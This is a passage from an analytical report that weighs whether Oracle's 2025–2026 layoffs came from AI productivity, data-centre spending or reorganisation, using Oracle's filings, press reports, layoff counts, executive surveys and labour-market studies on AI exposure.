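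Oracle also settled most of the budget early. At the end of August 2025, it expected the 2026 plan to cost $1,614 million, 77% of the total it expected in June 2026. The August estimate came five months before TD Cowen's note about job cuts and data-centre finance, and six months before Oracle's executives said AI was shrinking product teams.

Oracle later added $489 million to the budget, of which $302 million was for cloud and software and $98 million was for "other". It announced the increase in the same month that it made its claim about AI and product development, but most of the extra money was for staff outside product development.

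The early date doesn't rule out the other two explanations. By August 2025 Oracle had signed $99.8 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centres. Its executives could foresee the payments, and they may also have expected gains from AI that they didn't mention.

### Cerner and Oracle Health

Oracle paid $28.3 billion for Cerner in 2022. From June to August that year, Cerner brought in $1.4 billion of Oracle's $11.4 billion in revenue. Cerner had about 20,000 employees, according to Telecare Aware, a trade blog.

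A company that buys another of this size usually ends up with duplicate finance, marketing and recruitment teams. An early round of layoffs at Cerner under Oracle fits that pattern. Telecare Aware, which followed anonymous posts by staff, reported that those affected included staff in marketing, recruitment and process improvement, as well as several vice presidents, and that the cuts appeared to have mostly spared customer-facing staff.

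By March 2026, when Oracle cut 539 jobs in Kansas City, its layoffs went well beyond removing duplicate departments and included people who built the product. *Oracle Lays Off 539 Kansas City Employees* (Pennic, 2026) describes the site as Cerner's former headquarters and says the cuts reached the "operational core of the business". Software developers were the largest group in Oracle's letter to Missouri.

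Oracle Health had its own reasons to need fewer people in these jobs. It has lost hospitals to Epic, the largest American supplier of medical records software, and each loss reduces support and installation work. Oracle has also been building a new records system to replace Cerner's. Running both systems takes more people at first, but as customers move over, Oracle can shrink the team that maintains the old one. AI coding tools could lead to the same cuts, so the job titles don't show which explanation is right.

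Oracle Health isn't simply in decline, however. The US Department of Veterans Affairs is replacing its health records with Oracle's system, and the contract's maximum value is due to rise by over $17 billion, to more than $27 billion. Takano (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the department, wrote to co-chief executive Mike Sicilia in August to ask for a witness who could explain the increase. He also wanted to assess whether Oracle could do the work, and the higher maximum doesn't commit the department to spending that much. Still, a business with a contract of that size has reasons to keep experienced staff.

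### The estimate of 8,000 to 10,000 cuts

The Next Web reported in June that the deepest cuts were at Oracle Health, where 8,000 to 10,000 people lost their jobs, and credited the estimate to TD Cowen. If that were right, Oracle Health would account for a large part of the year's layoffs, and the reorganisation view would be much stronger. But The Next Web didn't date the estimate or name the document it came from.

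The figure can't have come from TD Cowen's January note on Oracle's finances, which Pennic's *Oracle May Cut 30k Jobs and Sell Cerner* (2026) covered at the time, because that note could only have forecast the spring cuts. The bank may have published a later estimate. Someone may also have misreported the January estimate, which was that job cuts could free up $8 billion to $10 billion in cash, according to IBTimes UK's *Oracle Layoffs 2026* (2026). It would be easy to mistake billions of dollars for thousands of people, but the matching numbers don't prove that anyone did.

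*Oracle Health Layoffs 2026* (2026), by the staffing firm KORE1, gives the same range of 8,000 to 10,000 people but doesn't list TD Cowen as a source. It cites CNBC, industry reporting and the firm's own placement data. It says Oracle cut about 30% of its "Revenue and Health Sciences" division on 31 March, and describes the people affected as Cerner-trained specialists, engineers and analysts. KORE1 recruits health technology staff, so it benefits if hospitals believe that thousands of them have just become available.

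Its numbers are also hard to reconcile. If 8,000 to 10,000 people were 30% of the division, the division had about 27,000 to 33,000 employees. That is far more than Cerner's 20,000, so the division must have included many people from elsewhere in Oracle, and some of those who left were presumably not Cerner specialists.

An estimate of 10,000 layoffs at Cerner had already circulated during the early round of cuts. Telecare Aware repeated it from The Register, which had taken it from a single online post. If it had been accurate, Cerner would have lost half its staff then, and another 8,000 to 10,000 cuts would have left almost no one unless Oracle had hired heavily in between.

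If Oracle laid off around 12,000 people in the spring, as Business Today reported, the estimate of 8,000 to 10,000 cuts at Oracle Health would also leave only 2,000 to 4,000 for sales, cloud, customer success and NetSuite worldwide. The estimate fits better with a spring total near 20,000. Oracle Health clearly lost a lot of people, but the estimate is too weak to support any calculation about the causes of the cuts.

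### From licences to subscriptions

Oracle used to earn most of its money by selling software licences. A bank, for example, might pay $1 million for the permanent right to run a database on its own machines, then $200,000 a year for updates and technical help. With a cloud subscription, Oracle runs the database, and the bank pays for as long as it uses the service.

The move from licences to cloud changes which employees Oracle needs. A licence salesperson often spends many months working towards one large payment, while a cloud customer can start small and use more later without negotiating a new purchase each time. Support engineers for licensed software deal with old versions installed on thousands of different systems, whereas in the cloud Oracle controls the machines and can update them. Customers who rent computing power also buy fewer servers, which reduces the work for hardware sales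 and repair staff. Oracle needs more people to build and run data centres, but someone who sold licences for 15 years can't easily move into those jobs.

In fiscal 2026 Oracle's licence revenue fell 9%, to $4.7 billion, while cloud infrastructure revenue rose 77%, to $18.1 billion. Oracle says some of its infrastructure services depend more heavily on a number of large customers. A few executives and lawyers can negotiate a contract worth billions of dollars, so such revenue can grow quickly without a matching increase in the sales force.

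Bloomberg's March report on the planned layoffs also supports this explanation. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg reported that Oracle wanted to rebalance its workforce and move further from software licensing into cloud infrastructure. In the management's discussion section of its 10-K, Oracle also links most of the plan's initiatives to its cloud business.

But the shift is too gradual to explain a sudden 13% fall in headcount. Licences brought in only 7% of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, and licence revenue fell by $464 million that year. Hardware revenue rose 5%. Software support revenue rose 1%, so Oracle still had many older installations to look after. Oracle believes it is in the "early stages" of moving its existing customers to the cloud. That move would probably lead to moderate cuts over many years, as the earlier plans did.

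### New leaders and a leaner sales force

New chief executives often reorganise a company soon after they take over, and Oracle lists "management changes" first among its reasons for adjusting its workforce. But Clay Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia can't have started the 2026 plan as chief executives, because Oracle approved it under Safra Catz, before they took over in September 2025. They may still have helped shape it, since Oracle had promoted both to president that June.

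Mark Hura took charge of worldwide sales in the same month that the new chief executives started. Hura had previously run cloud infrastructure sales in North America, and Magouyrk had run the infrastructure business. Oracle had put two people from its fastest-growing business in charge of much of the rest of the company, and they had less reason than their predecessors to protect the teams that sold older products.

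Oracle's spending on sales fits a reorganisation of this kind. In the cloud and software business, revenue rose 19% in fiscal 2026 while sales and marketing expenses fell 3%, which took them from 15% of revenue to 12%. In hardware, revenue rose 5% and sales and marketing expenses fell 15%. Oracle attributes the overall fall in these expenses mainly to lower employee costs. A cash shortage could also have caused the fall, but AI coding tools probably did not.

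### The charge that Oracle replaced Americans with cheaper workers

Within days of the March layoffs, critics accused Oracle of replacing American employees with foreign ones. Their main evidence was government data on H-1B visas. According to The American Bazaar, Oracle filed 2,690 H-1B petitions in federal fiscal year 2025 and 436 in the part of fiscal 2026 then on record. Blaze News, a conservative American outlet, ran a similar story. IBTimes UK's *Oracle Faces Backlash After Reportedly Trying to Hire Foreign Workers* went further and described a surge in applications, with thousands filed "shortly after" the layoffs.

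The dates don't support that version. The government's fiscal 2025 accounts for 86% of the petitions, and it ended in September 2025, six months before the largest round of layoffs. The later figure of 436 is no sign of a surge. It is also not evidence that Oracle was cutting back on visas, because it covers only part of a year and many petitions for new workers arrive in the spring.

The American Bazaar also points out that some petitions are to renew or extend existing visas, not to hire new employees. Even if all of Oracle's petitions had been for new hires, they would equal only about a third of the 9,000 drop in its US staff. Oracle dismissed visa holders too, according to the laid-off workers' letter.

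The charge that Oracle moved jobs abroad has a firmer basis, because Oracle says in the 10-K that it hires in lower-cost countries "to manage expenses". It doesn't say that it transferred the work of anyone it dismissed in fiscal 2026. Its staff outside the United States shrank that year, and ThePrint reported heavy layoffs in India, so a wholesale move abroad is unlikely. Oracle could still have closed a team in Seattle and given its work to an existing team in Bangalore, but checking this would require tracking the work of individual teams.

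Oracle had not publicly addressed the layoffs or the visa filings when The American Bazaar reported on them, and it did not immediately reply to Blaze News.

Some of the work may have gone to other companies instead. In *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success*, Millward (2026) reports that Rhos Dyke, whose firm Acropolis Advisors helps customers use Oracle products, said the September 2026 layoffs could mean more work for such partners. Dyke would benefit from that. Oracle's services business did spend $37 million more on outside contractors and $54 million less on employees in fiscal 2026, but both changes are small compared with its $4.2 billion of expenses.

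### Why the 2026 plan was so large

Oracle's habit of restructuring can't by itself explain the size of the 2026 plan. Restructuring cost the company $404 million in fiscal 2024 and $299 million in fiscal 2025, an average of about $350 million. In fiscal 2026 it cost $1,779 million. If $350 million is typical for a year, routine restructuring explains only about a fifth of the 2026 cost and leaves about $1.4 billion unexplained.

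Defenders of the reorganisation view can reply that Oracle had postponed cuts it would have to make eventually. The headcount partly supports this. IANS noted that by May 2026 Oracle had slightly fewer employees than before it bought Cerner. A year earlier, three years after the purchase, it still had more than before, by roughly the number who had joined from Cerner. The earlier layoffs had not reduced the total for long, if at all. But Oracle was also expanding its cloud business in those years, and some of the extra employees must have worked there.

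At a very rough average of $86,000 per job, $1.4 billion would pay for about 17,000 layoffs. Oracle Health and the older products could account for that many only if Oracle Health cut many thousands of jobs. The official notices show far fewer, and the press estimate is unreliable.

If Oracle was clearing a backlog of overdue savings, the layoffs should also end once the backlog is gone. Millward found from dozens of LinkedIn posts that another round, begun in September 2026, hit NetSuite and Cerner again, along with cloud infrastructure. Oracle may not have finished clearing the backlog by then, but cloud infrastructure is its fastest-growing business, and cuts there are hard to describe as overdue savings from an old acquisition.

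Even if Oracle had postponed thousands of cuts, it must have had some reason to stop postponing them in the summer of 2025. Possible reasons include the coming change of leadership and the cost of the data centres. Without that cost, Oracle might have kept trimming Cerner and its older products for a few hundred million dollars a year, as it did under the 2024 plan.

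## Testing the three explanations against Oracle's own figures

If one of the three explanations accounted for most of the cuts, that should show in who left Oracle, when they left and what happened to their work. The table lists the expected pattern for each explanation.

| | AI took over the work | Cash for data centres | Reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest cuts | Programmers, support and office staff | Costly staff whose work brings in little money soon | Licence sales, hardware, the former Cerner |
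| Timing | After the tools began to work | As data-centre commitments grew | Around the change of leaders, then tailing off |
| Work done afterwards | At least as much as before | Less, or the same under more strain | Less on old products, more on new ones |
| Later hiring | Few of the same jobs return | Some return once cash flow recovers | New jobs of a different kind |

The predictions overlap, and more than one explanation can be true. Lower spending on staff, for instance, would follow from any of them.

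### Which jobs went

Oracle divided its full-time staff into six functions in its June 2025 10-K and used essentially the same six a year later. The next table gives the counts for both years in thousands. The range shows how far each percentage could move if Oracle rounded every count to the nearest thousand.

| Function | May 2025 | May 2026 | Fall | Possible range | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
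| Research and development | 50 | 43 | 14% | 12–16% | AI, but only slightly |
| Sales and marketing | 31 | 25 | 19% | 16–22% | Reorganisation or cash |
| Services | 37 | 34 | 8% | 5–11% | Cash, weakly |
| Cloud and software operations | 29 | 26 | 10% | 7–14% | None clearly |
| General and administrative | 12 | 11 | 8% | 0–16% | None |
| Hardware | 3 | 2 | 33% | 0–57% | Reorganisation, very weakly |
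| Total | 162 | 141 | 13% | 12–14% | |

Sales and marketing shrank by a larger proportion than research and development, and rounding can't reverse that order. This is the most useful figure for separating the explanations, because Oracle's only specific claim about AI and staffing concerned product development. If every function had lost the same 13%, sales and marketing would have lost about 4,000 people and research and development about 6,500. They actually lost about 6,000 and about 7,000. Research and development therefore shrank at roughly the same rate as the whole company, but it should have stood out if AI coding tools had caused most of the 21,000 fall.

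The AI explanation could still fit these figures. Oracle was probably hiring developers for its cloud infrastructure at the same time, so other product teams would have lost more than 14%, perhaps far more. A 14% cut is also about what a company could make without losing output, going by the more cautious estimates of how much coding tools help. But a reorganisation would also shrink old product teams while new ones grew, so that pattern doesn't favour the AI explanation.

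The number of services staff, who include the consultants customers pay to install Oracle's products, fell by less than average. A company short of cash would want to keep people who bring in fees. The smaller fall counts slightly against the AI explanation, since AI agents ought to speed up migrations and so reduce the need for consultants.

Cloud and software operations include both support engineers and data centre staff. Chatbots might replace some of the engineers, but Oracle needs more people to run its new data centres, so a 10% net fall could hide a much larger cut in support. General and administrative staff work in areas such as finance and personnel, where office AI tools should help and where an acquisition like Cerner leaves duplicate teams. Their numbers may have fallen by 16% or not at all. The hardware count is so small that rounding makes its percentage nearly useless.

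The restructuring costs give a rough indication of whether these falls came from layoffs or resignations. Oracle seems to charge severance for sales staff to the business whose products they sell, so sales and cloud operations have to be counted together. They account for 43% of the fall in headcount, and the cloud and software business accounts for 37% of the plan's costs. Research and administration account for 38% of the fall, and the "other" row for 42% of the costs. Services account for 14% of the fall and 17% of the costs. If research staff had mostly resigned, the "other" row should have been much smaller. The match is loose, but it suggests that departures with severance drove the falls in all the large functions.

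### The United States and abroad

Oracle's US staff fell from 58,000 to 49,000, or 16%, and its staff outside the US fell from 104,000 to 92,000, or 12%. Because the headcounts are rounded, the US fall could be anywhere from 14% to 17% and the fall outside the US from 11% to 12%, so rounding does not explain the difference. US employees made up 36% of the workforce at the start of the year but 43% of the reduction.

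The cash view easily explains the split by country, since cutting an American job usually saves more than cutting an Indian one. The reorganisation view does too, because much of Oracle Health is in the United States. The AI view predicts no particular difference, since a coding agent works as well in Bangalore as in Austin, so the split isn't evidence for or against it.

Timing may also explain part of the gap. *Oracle has set aside $700M more for job cuts* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes slower departures in the European Union partly to its rules on collective redundancies. An employer planning cuts above a certain size must consult workers' representatives and notify the authorities, and the cuts can take effect no sooner than 30 days after that notice. Member states can extend the wait to 60 days. Some Europeans whose jobs Oracle had already decided to cut were therefore probably still counted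 as employees on 31 May. In Romania, where it employs about 4,000 people, Oracle cut around 500 jobs in June, just after the count.

### When Oracle recorded the cost

Oracle recorded large restructuring costs in two periods, with much smaller costs in the winter between them. The table shows these costs alongside its capital expenditure and free cash flow for the same quarters.

| Quarter | Restructuring cost ($ million) | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
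|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2025 | 402 | 8.5 | −0.4 |
| September to November 2025 | about 424 | 12.0 | −10.0 |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | 156 | 18.6 | −11.5 |
| March to May 2026 | about 822 | 16.5 | −1.9 |
| June to August 2026 | up to 94 | 28.5 | −5.4 |

The first figure comes from the 10-Q for that quarter, in which Oracle reported $402 million of restructuring expense, up from $73 million a year earlier. The autumn figure is what remains of the $826 million that Fortune gave for the first half of the year. With the winter's $156 million, the three quarters add up exactly to the $982 million that CRN took from the March 10-Q. (The $402 million covers all of Oracle's restructuring plans, so the autumn figure could be off by some millions. If the $982 million does too, the spring figure is $797 million.)

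So Oracle had recorded more than half of the year's cost by the end of February. On 10 March it told investors that AI coding tools were allowing it to use smaller product teams. That claim is consistent with the timing, because Oracle said it "had been" reorganising those teams, and coding agents were already in use elsewhere in the industry by the summer of 2025. But the earlier costs make it hard to date the start of the cuts to the March statement.

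The early costs also look too large for the layoffs that the press reported at the time. Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks large restructurings, lists more than 3,000 Oracle job cuts worldwide, announced on 5 September 2025. Divided among 3,000 people, $826 million would be $275,000 each, far more than Oracle's severance terms could produce for ordinary staff. Either Oracle had dismissed many more people by November than anyone reported, or it had already recorded severance for some of those it dismissed in the spring. In both cases, management had decided on a large part of the year's cuts before the winter.

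Companies normally record severance before employees leave. Under US accounting rules, a company that owes severance under an established policy records the expense once it will probably have to pay and can estimate the amount. If Oracle decided in August to close a team of 50 people in Bucharest, it might record the cost that month, consult the employees' representatives in September and give notice in October, with the last employees leaving in January. The September cuts in Eurofound's entry followed a similar timetable, with jobs due to end between 3 November and 3 January. A quarter with a low charge, such as the one that ended in February, may therefore still have had many departures.

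The costs Oracle recorded after the March statement don't suggest that the cuts were concentrated on programmers either. The year-end totals imply that the "other" row, which probably includes most software developers, made up only about a third of the spring costs, down from about half in the first nine months. CRN rounded the earlier share, so the comparison is approximate, but the share clearly fell. If Oracle had first proved its coding tools and then cut the developers it no longer needed, the developers' share would probably have risen.

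The timing supports the cash view, even though Oracle's cash shortfall was near zero in the summer of 2025. At the end of that August, Oracle had $455 billion of contracted revenue it had not yet earned, up from $138 billion three months before. It approved the restructuring plan in the same quarter it took on those contracts, most of which required it to build data centres. Its largest quarterly cash shortfall then came immediately before its largest round of layoffs. But Oracle was also preparing to change its chief executives in the summer of 2025, so the start of the plan fits the reorganisation view just as well.

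### Revenue per employee

Oracle's revenue per employee rose 35% in fiscal 2026, which could be read as evidence that AI had made its staff more productive. In its June results, Oracle (2026) reported revenue of $67.4 billion for the year, or about $478,000 for each of the 141,000 employees it had at the end of the year. The same calculation for fiscal 2025 gives $354,000.

Much of that came from renting out computing power. A data centre full of chips brings in a lot of money with few people, and it would do so even if nobody at Oracle used AI. Without cloud infrastructure revenue, the figure rose from about $291,000 to $349,000, or 20%. (This still counts the employees who run the infrastructure, because Oracle doesn't say how many there are.)

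Even 20% is too high, because the people who left in the spring worked for most of the year and helped earn its revenue, but were gone when Oracle counted its staff. In an extreme case, a firm could dismiss a tenth of its employees on the last day of the year and raise its revenue per employee by 11% without anyone doing more work.

| Staff count used for fiscal 2026 | Increase, all revenue | Increase, without cloud infrastructure |
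|---|---|---|
| 141,000 (everyone left on the first day) | 35% | 20% |
| 151,500 (departures spread evenly) | 25% | 12% |
| 162,000 (everyone left on the last day) | 17% | 4% |

The true figure probably lies between those in the last two rows, because Oracle made its biggest cuts in the tenth month of the fiscal year. Excluding cloud infrastructure, that means a gain of between 4% and 12%.

A gain like that fits all three explanations. Programmers with AI tools might have produced more, but Oracle could also have dismissed salespeople whose customers kept paying their subscriptions. Revenue from a three-year contract doesn't fall when the person who sold it leaves. Any loss would appear later, if nobody had found new customers.

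The summer of 2026 gives a slightly better test, because most of the people dismissed in March had left by then. Based on the growth rates in its September results, Oracle earned about $11.9 billion outside cloud infrastructure from June to August, roughly 3% more than a year before, with perhaps an eighth fewer staff. That growth, though only for one quarter, counts against the idea that the cuts immediately left essential work undone.

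Services are the closest thing to a measure of work, since customers pay largely for what Oracle's consultants do. That quarter, services revenue rose 5% while the cost of providing them fell 4%. AI could have helped the consultants work faster, or Oracle may have raised its prices, kept its consultants busier or passed work to other firms. The figures would look the same in each case.

### What Oracle spent on its staff

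Oracle's research staff fell by 14% in fiscal 2026, but employee-related research expenses rose by $234 million. Oracle reported total research and development spending of $10.3 billion, up from $9.9 billion. Late departures explain much of this, since Oracle paid most of the people who left for at least ten months of the year. Pay rises, stock awards and expensive AI specialists may account for the rest. The increase is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that Oracle was saving money on programmers.

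The savings had begun to appear by the summer of 2026. The tables in the September results allow a comparison with the same quarter of 2025, and leaving out stock awards gives a better idea of Oracle's cash costs. These figures are in millions of dollars.

| | June to August 2025 | June to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and marketing | 1,886 | 1,640 | −13% |
| Research and development | 1,844 | 1,734 | −6% |
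| Services | 1,050 | 1,001 | −5% |
| General and administrative | 288 | 278 | −3% |
| Total | 5,068 | 4,653 | −8% |

These four functions lost about 17,000 of the 21,000 jobs. Their costs fell by $415 million in the quarter, or about $1.7 billion a year. That is just under $100,000 per job, the bottom of the range assumed earlier for Oracle's cash cost per job. The true saving per job may be higher, because pay rises for the remaining staff would have offset some of it and the lines include costs other than pay. The comparison excludes cloud and hardware operations because their running costs rose so fast that they hide any saving on staff.

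In September, Stanciuc repeated TD Cowen's estimate of $8 billion to $10 billion, calling it the annual payroll savings from the cuts. Oracle's results that month suggest the true figure is several times lower. The $415 million was about 1.5% of what Oracle spent on servers, data centres and other long-lived assets in the same three months.

The saving matters much more to Oracle's profit margin. Spending in the cloud and software line rose 77% in a year, yet Oracle's adjusted operating profit stayed at 42% of revenue. Without the $415 million it would have been about 40%. According to Stanciuc's article on the $700 million, Hilary Maxson, the chief financial officer, told analysts that "simplification and efficiency actions" were helping to protect margins. The cash explanation is more believable if Oracle cut staff so that investors wouldn't see its profitability fall as data centres pushed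 costs up than if it cut them to pay for chips.

Research costs fell by only 6% even though research headcount had fallen by about 14% over the fiscal year. Some of those people had already left by August 2025, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same change. The gap could also mean that Oracle is paying the remaining developers more, or replacing ordinary developers with specialists, as the reorganisation view predicts. Oracle might also be spending part of the savings on AI tools, which would fit the AI view, but it doesn't publish what it spends on them.

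There is little sign that Oracle simply replaced employees with contractors. Its services business spent an extra $37 million on contractors in fiscal 2026, enough to pay about 370 people at an assumed $100,000 a year each, while the number of services employees fell by about 3,000.

### More cuts from June to December 2026

In August, Oracle told managers to list people to dismiss, according to a Business Insider report summarised by Tom's Hardware. The company wanted to lower its payroll before its second fiscal quarter began on 1 September, with some teams losing more than a tenth of their staff. Companies usually cut costs this way, by setting a payroll target tied to an accounting date. If AI had made particular jobs unnecessary, one would expect managers to identify the work that was no longer needed and then work out how many jobs to cut. But executives who believed AI would let every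 team manage with fewer people could also set a target, so the evidence favours the cash view without ruling out AI.

Tom's Hardware said that cuts on this scale would have to fit into the roughly $300 million left in the 2026 Restructuring Plan or lead to a new plan. In its September 10-Q, Oracle instead enlarged the existing plan by $700 million, to about $2.8 billion, to cover "additional actions that we expect to take".

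The $2.8 billion is an estimate of the plan's total cost, up from a previous maximum of $2.1 billion. Stanciuc wrongly described it as a reserve and wrote that Oracle had already booked about $2.1 billion of it. Oracle had recorded at most $1.9 billion by the end of August. That leaves about $900 million, enough for roughly 7,500 to 16,000 layoffs at the average costs implied by press estimates of the earlier cuts.

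The size of this increase counts against the idea that Oracle was just clearing a backlog. Oracle also enlarged its 2024 plan in the second year, so an increase alone would be weak evidence. But this addition was only slightly smaller than the entire 2024 plan, which cost $746 million.

Over the summer Oracle sold $20 billion of new shares and collected $11.4 billion from customers in advance, and it ended August with $37 billion in cash and securities. It then cut more jobs, which doesn't fit a simple shortage of cash. A wish to protect margins or reassure lenders about the years ahead would explain those cuts better, and so would AI tools that had kept improving.

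The layoffs of 14 September began with an email worded much like the one in March. Millward described some of those affected from their LinkedIn profiles. One was a support engineer of 12 years' standing who used ChatGPT, Claude and other AI systems to analyse logs and solve customers' problems faster. Another was a security analyst who used OpenAI's Codex to automate tasks. Rhos Dyke, the Oracle partner, thought the cuts could be a sign that AI was replacing some engineering work. The profiles don't show this, because a great many technical employees used AI tools by late 2026, and a group of dismissed engineers would include some of them whatever the reason for the cuts.

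Millward also found a laid-off manager who had worked on repairs to keep GPUs available in Oracle's data centres. None of the three explanations predicts that cut very well, because the work belongs to Oracle's fastest-growing business, it keeps expensive equipment earning money, and a coding agent can't replace a faulty chip. One profile proves little, but it suggests that Oracle makes some cuts for local reasons that no general explanation covers.

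In October, Oracle widened a voluntary exit offer to eligible US workers. Workers decide for themselves whether to accept such offers, so the company can't target jobs that AI has taken over as precisely as it can with layoffs. A voluntary scheme makes more sense as a way to reduce payroll in general.

### The "130,000+" figure

The *People* page on Oracle's website listed "130,000+" employees on 21 September 2026. This figure is a minimum, apparently the sum of three regional minimums: 55,000+ in the Americas, 55,000+ in Japan and Asia Pacific, and 20,000+ in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The difference from May's 141,000 is therefore not evidence of another 11,000 departures.

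If Oracle rounded each region down to the nearest 5,000, the true total could be anything from 130,000 to just under 145,000. For example, 59,000, 58,000 and 24,000 employees would round down to the figures on the page but add up to 141,000. Oracle had begun cutting more jobs by then, but the page doesn't show how many.

### Rehiring and the quality of service

If Oracle cut people whose work still needed doing, it should eventually have to hire some of them back, or customers should notice. Hale reported that Oracle was recruiting for AI and data-centre roles in September, but the company hasn't said whether it refilled any of the jobs it cut. Recruiting for different work fits the reorganisation view best. It also fits the cash view, since Oracle needs those people to bring new data centres into use.

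The results for the summer contain no obvious sign of damage. Oracle added 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity and, since the end of May, had delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to AI customers. Revenue from cloud applications grew 10%. Revenue from software support fell 1%, after growing 1% in fiscal 2026, and licence revenue fell 15%. Oracle attributes the fall in software revenue to customers moving to its cloud, which has been happening for years, although customers might also cancel support if it became slower.

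One quarter is too short to tell whether Oracle cut too deeply. Most business customers can't replace a database or a hospital records system within a few months, even if support gets much worse. Any damage to support revenue and contract renewals probably wouldn't appear until fiscal 2027 or 2028.

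## How far companies that blame AI for layoffs can be believed

Oracle was one of many employers that linked job cuts to AI in 2026. "AI washing" means attributing a decision to AI when other reasons explain it better. Outsiders can rarely prove AI washing in a single case, because the company holds the records. But they can look at what the company stood to gain by naming AI, and at how similar claims by other companies turned out.

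### Why companies exaggerate, and why they keep quiet

A company that says AI lets fewer people do the same work can present layoffs as progress, rather than admit that sales are weak or that it hired too many people in a boom. The AI explanation is "the kind of thing investors want to hear," Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, said in CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*.

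A company that blames AI for layoffs can mislead without lying. It might cut staff in one product area to fund another where it plans to use more AI, an example CFO Brew also gives. Its executives can honestly call those cuts AI-related, even though no software does the work of the people they laid off.

Companies also have reasons to play down AI's role in layoffs. In an interview excerpted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025), Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a personnel software firm, spoke of the "real reputational risk" of attributing a layoff to AI. Customers may object, and politicians may propose new rules. Employees who suspect they are training their own replacements have little reason to help introduce the tools.

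Oracle has more reason to exaggerate AI's role in its job cuts than to understate it. Any savings it makes with its own AI products help its sales staff sell them. It also rents computing power to AI companies, which can pay their bills only if other businesses believe that AI is worth buying. And in March 2026 its shareholders were worried that AI would make business software cheap to copy.

But Oracle had more to gain from mentioning AI to some audiences than to others. In March it told investors that AI let it use smaller product teams. Three weeks later, in its letter to the people it dismissed, it mentioned only a "broader organizational change". Oracle may have told each group what suited the company. It's also possible that the claim about product teams was true and that everyone dismissed got the same letter, including thousands of people outside those teams.

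### The Challenger count

The most widely quoted count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new jobs. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 692,510 job cuts that US-based employers announced from January to November 2026. Employers cited AI for 142,393 of them, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

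The next table divides the year into periods. It combines those totals with the figures to July from Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) and the November figure from *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. The August to October row is the remainder.

| 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts for which employers cited AI | Share |
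|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August to October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The share of cuts attributed to AI swings because a few big employers can dominate a month, not because AI tools got worse in August and improved in November. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May alone, as CME Group (2026) reported, so May and November together account for 42% of the year's total.

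The number of cuts attributed to AI has also risen less since 2025 than AI's share of all announced cuts. The number rose 2.6-fold, while the share more than quadrupled, from about 5% to 21%. The share grew faster because total cuts fell 41%. More than half of that fall was in government, which had announced very large cuts the year before.

CME Group explains that Challenger counts and categorises the layoffs that companies announce, using state labour departments' data on mass layoffs. It adds that Challenger doesn't separate cuts planned soon from those planned for later. In November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, rose to 15,790 that month from 1,380 a year earlier. Challenger probably counted most of the cuts in Procter & Gamble's four-year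 plan in that one month.

More importantly, the count records the reasons employers give. Human Resources Director points out that it isn't an independent measure of what drove each cut. The count rises by 4,000 if a company blames AI for 4,000 layoffs it would have made anyway, but doesn't change if another company replaces 500 support staff with a chatbot and calls it "restructuring".

The category also mixes layoffs made because AI does people's work with layoffs made to help pay for AI. CFi.CN lists the software company Atlassian among those that blamed AI for large layoffs in 2026. Atlassian said it was cutting about a tenth of its staff partly to pay for more investment in AI.

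Oracle would be hard to include in any such count because it never said how many of its job cuts were due to AI. A researcher could reasonably record anything from zero to many thousands, depending on whether they used its dismissal letters or its 10-K. Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks job cuts at technology companies, avoids this problem by counting all cuts regardless of the reason, so its totals don't show how many jobs have been lost to AI.

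### What executives report in surveys

Surveys can avoid some of the publicity motives because executives answer without their company's name attached. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 1,006 executives worldwide. About 60% said their organisation had already reduced headcount in anticipation of what AI would do, including 21% who reported large reductions. Only 2% reported large reductions because of AI already in use.

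This is the best evidence that companies often cut jobs first and hope the technology catches up. It increases the likelihood that Oracle made some of its cuts this way, as Bloomberg's report about roles Oracle expected to need less also suggests. But respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as "in anticipation", and managers who made ordinary cuts may prefer to remember them as preparation for AI.

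A much larger survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), found far less change. It covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. More than 80% reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

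The two results conflict less than they appear to. The larger survey covers ordinary firms of all kinds, many of them small, and its average can be near zero even if a few big companies made deep cuts. CFi.CN, summarising several studies, reports relatively high job cuts at large companies that adopt AI, a group that includes Oracle. Still, if 60% of all employers had cut jobs because of AI, the larger survey should have detected it, so the 60% figure probably applies to companies that are unusually interested in AI.

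### Jobs that are more and less exposed to AI

Labour economists can test the claims without relying on companies' stated reasons. They rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then check whether employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen relative to the rest.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records of millions of US workers from ADP, the country's largest payroll processor. It compares workers within the same firm, so a company's falling sales or high borrowing costs would not by themselves produce a difference. After generative AI spread, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same occupations stayed steady or grew. The result held when the researchers excluded technology firms, which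 had hired too many people during the pandemic.

The 13% decline is relative to young workers in unexposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 13% of those in exposed occupations lost their jobs. If a firm's young staff in unexposed occupations grew from 100 to 110, a 13% relative decline would mean that its young staff in exposed occupations fell from 100 to about 96. Much of that fall could come from hiring fewer graduates.

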